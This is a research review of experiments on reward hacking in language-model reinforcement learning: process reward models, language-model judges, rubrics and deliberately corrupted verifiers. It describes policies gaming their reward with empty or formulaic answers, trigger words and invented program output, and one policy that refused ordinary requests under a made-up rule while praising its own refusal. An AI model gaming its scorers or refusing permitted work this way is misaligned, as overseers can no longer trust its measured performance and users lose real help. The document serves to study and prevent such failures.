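Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. Their measure of the true reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

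Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs with loose KL constraints did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is better.

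These methods learn from a fixed set of preference pairs and never use a reward model to score new responses, so over-optimisation can occur even when the policy cannot search for responses that a separate scorer overrates. The usual training statistics were not useful for detecting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in identifying the preferred response had little or no relation to the win rate. Correcting for length, a well-known bias in preference data, did not remove the decline.

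### What a gold model cannot show

All these results rely on the gold model as a stand-in for human judgement. They measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. An example published by Gao and colleagues shows this second gap. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is right, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With 30,000 responses, the proxy selected a sentence about potholes, which is wrong, but the gold model gave it a higher score of 0.55.

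A related problem is that the gold model and the proxy can share errors. If both overrate a confident tone, both scores will rise as the policy becomes more confident, even where human readers would see a decline, and the experiment will underestimate over-optimisation. The experiment could also overestimate it, because a heavily optimised policy writes text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, and the gold model may wrongly give such text a low score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* took its gold model and its proxies from different model families, which should reduce the overlap in their errors but can't eliminate it.

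The gold models also measured general preference rather than sound reasoning. In mathematics, experimenters can instead use an answer key as the true reward to test what happens when a learned reward model scores the reasoning itself.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which is meant to show the policy where it went wrong. For training, developers often combine the step scores into a single number, such as their minimum or product.

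In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The reward came only from a process reward model, and they used the answer key only to measure accuracy. When this model was Skywork, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent, or about one of the 30 problems.

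To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the trained policy's after rewording. Rewording thus removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, which came from style. The remaining 57 per cent was not necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy hardly moved. The comparison also lacks reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so it cannot show whether rewording lowers scores in general. That effect is probably small, because rewording changed scores by only 0.02 on average in a separate test on a larger Skywork model.

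A second process reward model, from the Qwen family, identifies the first wrong step in a solution, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model did not penalise this sentence because it contains no error.

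This failure would have been hard to predict from tests on fixed texts. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the Qwen model lowered its score by 0.78 on average, and the larger Skywork model by only 0.15. They also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the search found none that worked on the Qwen model. Yet in training the policy exploited the Qwen model faster and more completely. Gupta and Joshi cite this case as evidence that a verifier's accuracy on fixed texts poorly predicts how well it will hold up in training.

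The setting was unfavourable to honest learning because a policy this small can hardly solve such problems, so it had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, as on the harder prompt in the theoretical example. It also had little accuracy to lose. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy on easier problems. The same small policy was trained twice, once with ordinary GRPO on checked answers and once with the product of the Qwen model's step scores as the only reward. The first run reached 71.11 per cent on GSM8K and the second 31.16 per cent. On MATH-500, a harder set, the figures were 39.8 and 14.2 per cent.

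With a policy of 7 billion parameters, the same change of reward made almost no difference on GSM8K, at 92.33 and 92.00 per cent. A stronger policy finds more correct solutions, which may have kept the process reward in line with real success for longer. A stronger policy can still exploit the reward, though. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy that learned to get high scores with empty or nonsensical responses. The rise and fall also appears outside mathematics. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a policy was trained against a process reward model fitted to 10,000 attempts. Its success rate rose and then fell, while the process reward kept increasing.

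### Changing how step scores enter training

Part of the trouble comes from the way developers combine the step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the usual method of summing the scores with taking the lowest one. With a sum, each additional high-scoring step adds reward. If every step scores 0.5, ten harmless planning steps get a reward of 5, while a sound four-step solution gets 2. With the minimum, both get 0.5, which removes the incentive to pad, but planning without ever solving the problem still gets as much reward as solving it.

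In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 for the base model. Training on the minimum score instead stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the average reached 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent of a run rewarded only for correct answers. A process reward model can therefore produce real improvement for a while. But at about step 270 the reward for correct answers, which was recorded but not used for training, dropped sharply while the process reward rose. In such cases the policy gave empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The 49.3 per cent comes from the best saved version of the policy, and finding that version required the benchmark answers.

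Cheng and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a reward for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The average then rose to 53.3 per cent, the best result for this model. But when they doubled the weight of the process reward in this mixture while training a related model, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps.

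VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, applies ordinary GRPO without the process reward model when a group of responses contains both right and wrong answers, since the answer key is then informative. It uses the model's step scores only when all the answers are wrong and GRPO would provide no learning signal. Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, compared with the group average. A trick that raises every score in the group equally gets no credit, but one that appears in only some of the responses still can.

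With VeriGate, the small policy reached 72.10 per cent on GSM8K. It reached 71.00 per cent when the process reward was restricted to groups in which every answer was wrong but still used the product of step scores, and 67.7 per cent with the new way of assigning credit but without that restriction. Either change alone undid most of the collapse. VeriGate improved modestly on ordinary GRPO, raising the average over six benchmarks from 24.8 to 27.8 per cent, mostly because of gains on one set of competition problems.

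To check whether the reasoning had also improved, Agrawal and colleagues scored the responses with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd. The policy trained only on the Qwen model's scores got 0.51 on the Qwen model and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while the VeriGate policy got 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy had clearly adapted to the peculiarities of the Qwen model. Agrawal and colleagues take the VeriGate policy's higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning, but in this comparison the two policies earned almost the same reward for correct answers, 0.017 and 0.016.

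## Experiments with language-model judges and rubrics

Developers use language-model judges for tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice, and for mathematics, where rules for matching answers to the key can be too strict. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. But a judge's flexibility gives the policy more ways to get credit for a wrong answer.

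### Judges that compare answers with a key

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four mathematics collections. Over 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules rejected 14 per cent of right answers on average, and more when a stronger model had written them. Huang and colleagues therefore added a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every answer the rules rejected. Trained with this hybrid as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached a best average of 57.3 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 per cent with the rules alone.

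They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers that the judge accepted rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68 to 73 per cent. However, the more accurate judge worked less well as a reward. At about iteration 450, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the oracle reward, which was based on GPT-4o's assessment of responses to 1,000 training problems. The oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce meaningless text that the judge accepted as a correct answer. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 per cent, hardly better than with the rules alone.

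The original judge caused no such trouble in training, but it could still be fooled. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers, it accepted more than a fifth of the answers in several categories. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find these weaknesses during training. If so, a judge that works in training with one policy may fail with a stronger one.

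Both versions of this judge are generative, meaning they write some reasoning before the verdict, whereas a discriminative verifier returns the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested one discriminative verifier, xVerify. It accepted about 1 per cent or less of the answers in each main category of attack, and when they trained a policy on it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward. Their two explanations are that a discriminative verifier has no intermediate reasoning for a manipulative answer to steer, and that training it only to separate right from wrong may teach it to ignore irrelevant features. The experiment can't separate these explanations from each other or from the effect of size, since xVerify was twice as large as the judge that failed. But xVerify had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the other judge's failure.

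Larger judges have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even leading commercial models sometimes accept nearly empty responses as correct. GPT-4o accepted one kind up to 35 per cent of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that when a judge with this weakness supplied the reward, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs turned into the same formulaic opening, with no solution after it. In another experiment in their survey, five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

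### What rubrics add

Without an answer key, a judge can give each response an overall score, or it can work from a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini then graded the responses of Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

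On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with rubrics scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's scores without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7 per cent.

In a further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, much of the gain came from the reference answers. Training on the judge's unaided scores gave 23.9 per cent, and letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7. A machine-written rubric gave 35.9 when it was based on reference answers and 32.0 when it was not. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8, so the machine-written ones based on reference answers were at least as good for this purpose.

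In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench test. Some of the 31 per cent gain may therefore come from responses that suited this judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because its questions have an answer key.

### Wrongly credited criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rubric reward is undeserved. They graded the same responses with the training judge and with a panel of three stronger models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The paired runs differed only in the judge.

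Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and all three models reject criteria totalling 8, the rate is 40 per cent.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
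|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. By the end, no panel model would have credited most of the newly credited criteria. This share can rise even if the policy does not exploit the judge more often, because deserved credits become rarer. If new credits fall from 100 to 62 and 40 are still undeserved, the undeserved share rises from 40 to 65 per cent. Either way, the reward was by then a poor measure of progress. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate rose by about as much.

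The judges' errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Judges marked a criterion as met when the response satisfied only some of its parts, treated something implied as if it were stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

A different model graded both policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using the doctors' criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. This evidence of a decline under the weak judge does not depend on the panel or the training rubrics, though it does depend on another language model's grading.

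Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, with 100 as perfect agreement, the panel models and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the panel was no more reliable than the strong training judge, and some of the credits it rejected in that judge's runs may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini was only about five points behind, which shows that a fixed test can give little warning of problems in training. Each of the four runs took place only once, so the size of the difference between them could partly be chance.

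### Judge error and rubric error

The panel and the training judge apply the same rubric, so disagreements between them point to errors in applying it but don't reveal what it leaves out. To detect such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the policy trained using the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent without it.

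The judges without a rubric also rated separate qualities of the responses from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding something or being correct.

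Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for mentioning particular facts and one for making no false claims, all equally weighted. A short answer with five of the facts and no errors scores 6 out of 10. A long answer with eight of the facts and several false claims scores 8, even if the judge grades every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses became longer and contained more incorrect claims during training, but they did not train on a rebalanced rubric to test whether the weights were the cause.

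The verdicts without a rubric are not neutral either, because the judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Many patients and doctors would probably agree with that standard, but it disadvantages the kind of response that the rubrics encouraged. No human readers compared the two policies.

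A stronger training judge reduced even this problem. When responses were judged without a rubric, the loss of overall quality in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 and 0.31. Judge error therefore caused part of the loss with the weak judge. The remainder is an upper estimate of the loss caused by the rubric itself, because the strong judge also made mistakes.

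*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultation, this time in three repeated runs. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons, and a judge from another model family preferred it in nearly all. But the two judges disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Rubric training therefore does not always make responses worse. Its effect seems to depend on how well the criteria cover what matters in each field.

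### How soon a policy finds a bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a judge's normal score whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of good wishes, or praise of itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of these four biases on two tasks, instruction following and medical conversation, for a total of eight runs.

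The policy exploited six of the eight biases, starting between step 68 and step 478 depending on the bias. Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation by a growing gap between the two scores and a growing share of high-scoring responses with the feature. They attribute the differences in timing to how common the feature was in good responses, relative to bad ones, during the first 60 steps. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 if the feature is equally common in both and below 1 if it is more common in bad responses.

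In the three runs where exploitation began earliest, at steps 68, 91 and 116, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.57 on one task and 0.53 on the other, and exploitation began only at steps 460 and 478. When a feature appears mostly in bad responses, their lower normal scores offset some of the bonus, so training reinforces the feature more slowly. Six runs with one small model is a small sample, but the pattern also held when Wang and colleagues made the bonus smaller or larger. The two unexploited biases may still be harmful, since the runs may have ended too early.

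Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 per cent, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praise policy scored 23.7 per cent on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for the policy trained without a bias. But the self-praise policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge compares responses, by 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same patterns.

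### A reference judge with the same weakness

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They adapted the gold-model design to judges, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, scoring responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned about the response, which they had learned to do from the reference judge's written reasoning.

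Policies trained on judges that did not reason showed the familiar pattern, in which training reward approached the maximum while the reference judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Rubrics written by the reference judge did not prevent it either. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

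Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of the policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The reference judge gave these responses high scores, so the curves alone make the reasoning judges look successful. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick did not help. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. It won about 90 per cent of comparisons in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. The policies trained from two other models did less well on that benchmark.

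The training judges may have inherited the reference judge's weaknesses by learning from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies no longer ended with high reference scores. Their scores showed the usual rise and fall instead. This result is consistent with inherited weaknesses, although the experiment did not test for them directly. Agreement with the reference judge on fixed examples again predicted little about the results of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with it slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3 out of 100), yet only training against the 14-billion-parameter judge produced a visible fall in the reference score.

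These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose discriminative verifier was more robust than the generative one, but the tasks differ. xVerify only had to decide whether an answer matched a key, while Liu and colleagues' judges had to rate open-ended responses, and those ratings depend on many features that a policy can imitate.

### What a panel of judges can establish

Using several judges from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. On the main test, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

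effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. If the same correlation applied to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, its three judges would count as about 1.7.

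Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of items, almost the same as its best member. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. Many of these items were ambiguous enough to divide human annotators, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on this test.

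Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, this change lowers the share that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, whereas halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 would lower it to 2.0 per cent. In the tests themselves, the share that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading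 the activations. More accurate judges may not be more independent, though, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models are especially likely to agree when both are wrong.

A panel can still help detect over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also tracks the scores of a training judge and a stronger judge from another family, points out that a constant bias in either judge cannot create a growing gap. If one judge always scores 0.1 too high, the gap is off by the same amount throughout training. A panel that is too strict by a constant amount therefore cannot explain the rise from 39 to 65 per cent in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. However, the effect of a bias for or against a particular feature can change during training. If the panel marks long answers too harshly and the policy's answers grow longer, the gap will grow even if the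 answers are just as good.

A widening gap between the training judge and the panel is a good reason to suspect the reward. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because training can push a policy towards errors that both share, as it did with Liu and colleagues' reference judge. The expert comparison in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter, because the experts graded responses from GPT-4 models rather than from the policies trained against a judge.

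## Experiments that plant known errors in a correct verifier

On some tasks a program can mark every answer exactly, so the true reward doesn't depend on the opinion of a stronger model or of experts, as it did in the experiments with judges. Experimenters add a chosen error to the program's verdicts and train on the corrupted verdicts. The uncorrupted program still supplies the true reward at every step, so they can see how far the training reward diverges from it and which error caused the divergence.

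### Four courses of training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small open base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four responses per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the policy could not raise its reward by memorising answers.

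The planted errors were either random or systematic. The systematic errors depended on a feature of the response, such as a word, that the policy could learn to produce or avoid.

The runs followed four patterns. In the ideal run, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a delayed run, the true reward lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls at a clearly lower level. In a collapse, the true reward eventually falls. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

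| What the verifier does wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
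| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The base models started at 20.6 and 16.2 per cent. Not all of the improvement is better arithmetic, even in the ideal runs. Making Qwen's base model choose its words less randomly, without any training, raised its accuracy to 53.3 per cent, so Qwen's plateaus are only modestly above what the base model could already do. "Delayed" is also too favourable a description of OLMo's run with random rejections, because it ended 13.5 points below the ideal run and only a longer run could show whether that gap closes.

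Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

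The plateau when the verifier accepts approximate answers shows how false positives can stop learning. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close to the correct answer, so the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer. Rewards were then equal within almost every group, which left GRPO with almost no differences to learn from, and accuracy stayed roughly where it was when the proxy reward reached its maximum.

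### Why "Certainly" stalls training and "python" ruins it

Both words earn full reward whether or not the answer is right, but they led to different responses. With "Certainly", the policy started with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the output because it could not run the program. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

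Early in training most answers are wrong, so a response with the trigger word gets a large advantage. The update reinforces both the word and the problem-solving approach that accompanies it. Once nearly every response contains the word, all rewards are equal and accuracy depends on that approach.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain trigger t

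Here A* is the advantage a perfect verifier would assign. Suppose two of four responses are right, so the right ones have A* = +1 and the wrong ones have A* = −1. If the trigger occurs in both right responses and one wrong one, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it occurs only in the wrong ones, C is −1.

The other factor is how often the base model already produces the trigger. To test both factors, they trained a separate policy for each of 51 three-word phrases that occurred in 5 to 15 per cent of OLMo's responses before training. Of these phrases, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 had a negative one. The four examples below show the pattern.

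| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, since the policy learned them along with correct working. "Reason step by" led to collapse, because the policy began repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as frequent, and disappeared during training. This fits Rad and colleagues' equations, in which the most common of several equally rewarded approaches displaces the others, so correct solutions can displace a rare bad habit even when the verifier rewards both.

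Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two factors, but the examples suggest a less smooth relationship. The product's sign separates plateaus from the other outcomes, yet an error with a product of −0.008 was harmless, while one with a product of −0.017 led to total collapse. The two factors are more useful for ranking risks than for predicting final accuracy.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

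The "python" verifier ruined training even though its false positive rate was very low at the start. The verifier that rejected English had a false negative rate near 100 per cent but only slowed training.

In a closer comparison, Egashira and colleagues kept the type of error the same but changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the right value. This verifier made strictly fewer errors on any given set of responses, yet training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that errors on both sides cancel out, while a one-sided rule teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

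The effect of the same error can also depend on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But accepting approximate answers, which only stalled the base models, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested. It could already produce nearly correct answers, and the reward did little to favour exact ones.

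The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 per cent, the policy did not exploit the word at all. A wrong answer containing it earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1. For a similar reason, a systematic error can behave like noise if its trigger is hard to hit. For example, rewarding responses whose length fell within a certain range mostly just delayed learning.

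These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which trained for only 250 steps.

### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

Perfect checking may be possible some of the time, for example when experts can mark a small sample. Egashira and colleagues therefore alternated the faulty verifier with the perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, the errors that had caused plateaus caused delays instead. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and they had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent it.

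In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned nothing useful from the steps that used it and improved only through the steps that used the perfect verifier. A developer watching the faulty verifier's reward would see it stay at its maximum while the policy was still improving.

### Studies that find random noise tolerable

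Two studies with planted errors reached much more reassuring conclusions. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They swapped the rewards for right and wrong answers on a randomly chosen share of the problems. With 40 per cent of problems affected, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent for clean rewards. At 50 per cent, where J is zero and the reward carries no information, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with clean rewards and tolerated less noise.

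Another of their runs came close to the 72 per cent without checking any answers. They rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to", and accuracy peaked at 70.21 per cent, then fell as the policy kept rethinking its solutions until it hit the length limit. Most of the rise from 5 per cent therefore required no information about correctness. Checking answers raised the peak by a further 5.6 points without noise, but by only 1.8 points with 40 per cent noise.

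Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert every test result for all 16 responses. The true reward was the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, minus a penalty for responses without a code block. Late in training, it was 0.890 with clean rewards. Noise of up to 20 per cent lowered it by less than one point, and 30 per cent noise lowered it by 2.0 points. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20 per cent noise the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points or a gain of 1.8. Peak scores fell by 8.3 points at 40 per cent noise and by 30.1 at 50 per cent.

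Inverting a whole group has a simple effect on GRPO. If p is the probability of inversion, the advantages keep their values with probability 1 − p and change sign with probability p, so on average

E[A′] = (1 − 2p) · A

At 30 per cent noise, the average signal is 0.4 times as strong but still favours correct answers. At 50 per cent the signal is zero, yet the policy improved from 0.487 to a peak of about 0.60, because the noise did not affect the penalty for a missing code block. Some of the gain in the other runs may also have come from learning the format.

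Errors in individual responses did more damage than errors in whole groups. At 10 per cent noise, inverting whole groups lowered the peak from 0.900 to 0.891, while inverting randomly chosen single responses lowered it to 0.864. In the second case, only about 19 per cent of groups of 16 responses contain no error (0.9¹⁶). Single errors also create a training signal in groups that should give none. If all 16 responses are right and the verifier rejects one, GRPO gives that one an advantage of nearly −4. Inverting the whole group would leave all the rewards equal, so every advantage would stay at zero.

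Lv and colleagues had argued that noise in single responses hardly matters, so they altered rewards problem by problem. The two results may be compatible, since PPO does not rescale rewards within each group. However, Plesner and colleagues repeated the single-response runs at most twice per model.

They also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.704, and the true reward then declined while the judge's reward rose. Each judge had only one run, but the results differ greatly from those with planted noise. A verifier that is "good enough" when its errors are random may not be good enough when its errors depend on the response.

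### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead of the verdict. They started with a published set of supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had trained on these as entirely incorrect labels and found that it worked surprisingly well. Zhu and Kang rechecked the set and removed 16.4 per cent of it, mostly because those answers were right, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

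Training the same model on these labels gave accuracies 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than training on clean data. The model did no better than one rewarded merely for putting an answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100 per cent. Five modified algorithms, one of which was given the true error rate, brought no consistent improvement when 50 per cent of the labels were wrong.

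The average training reward was 149 per cent higher with the wrong labels than with the right ones. The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so the policy could reproduce them more easily than it could solve the problems. Anyone comparing the two runs by proxy reward alone would have chosen the worse policy.

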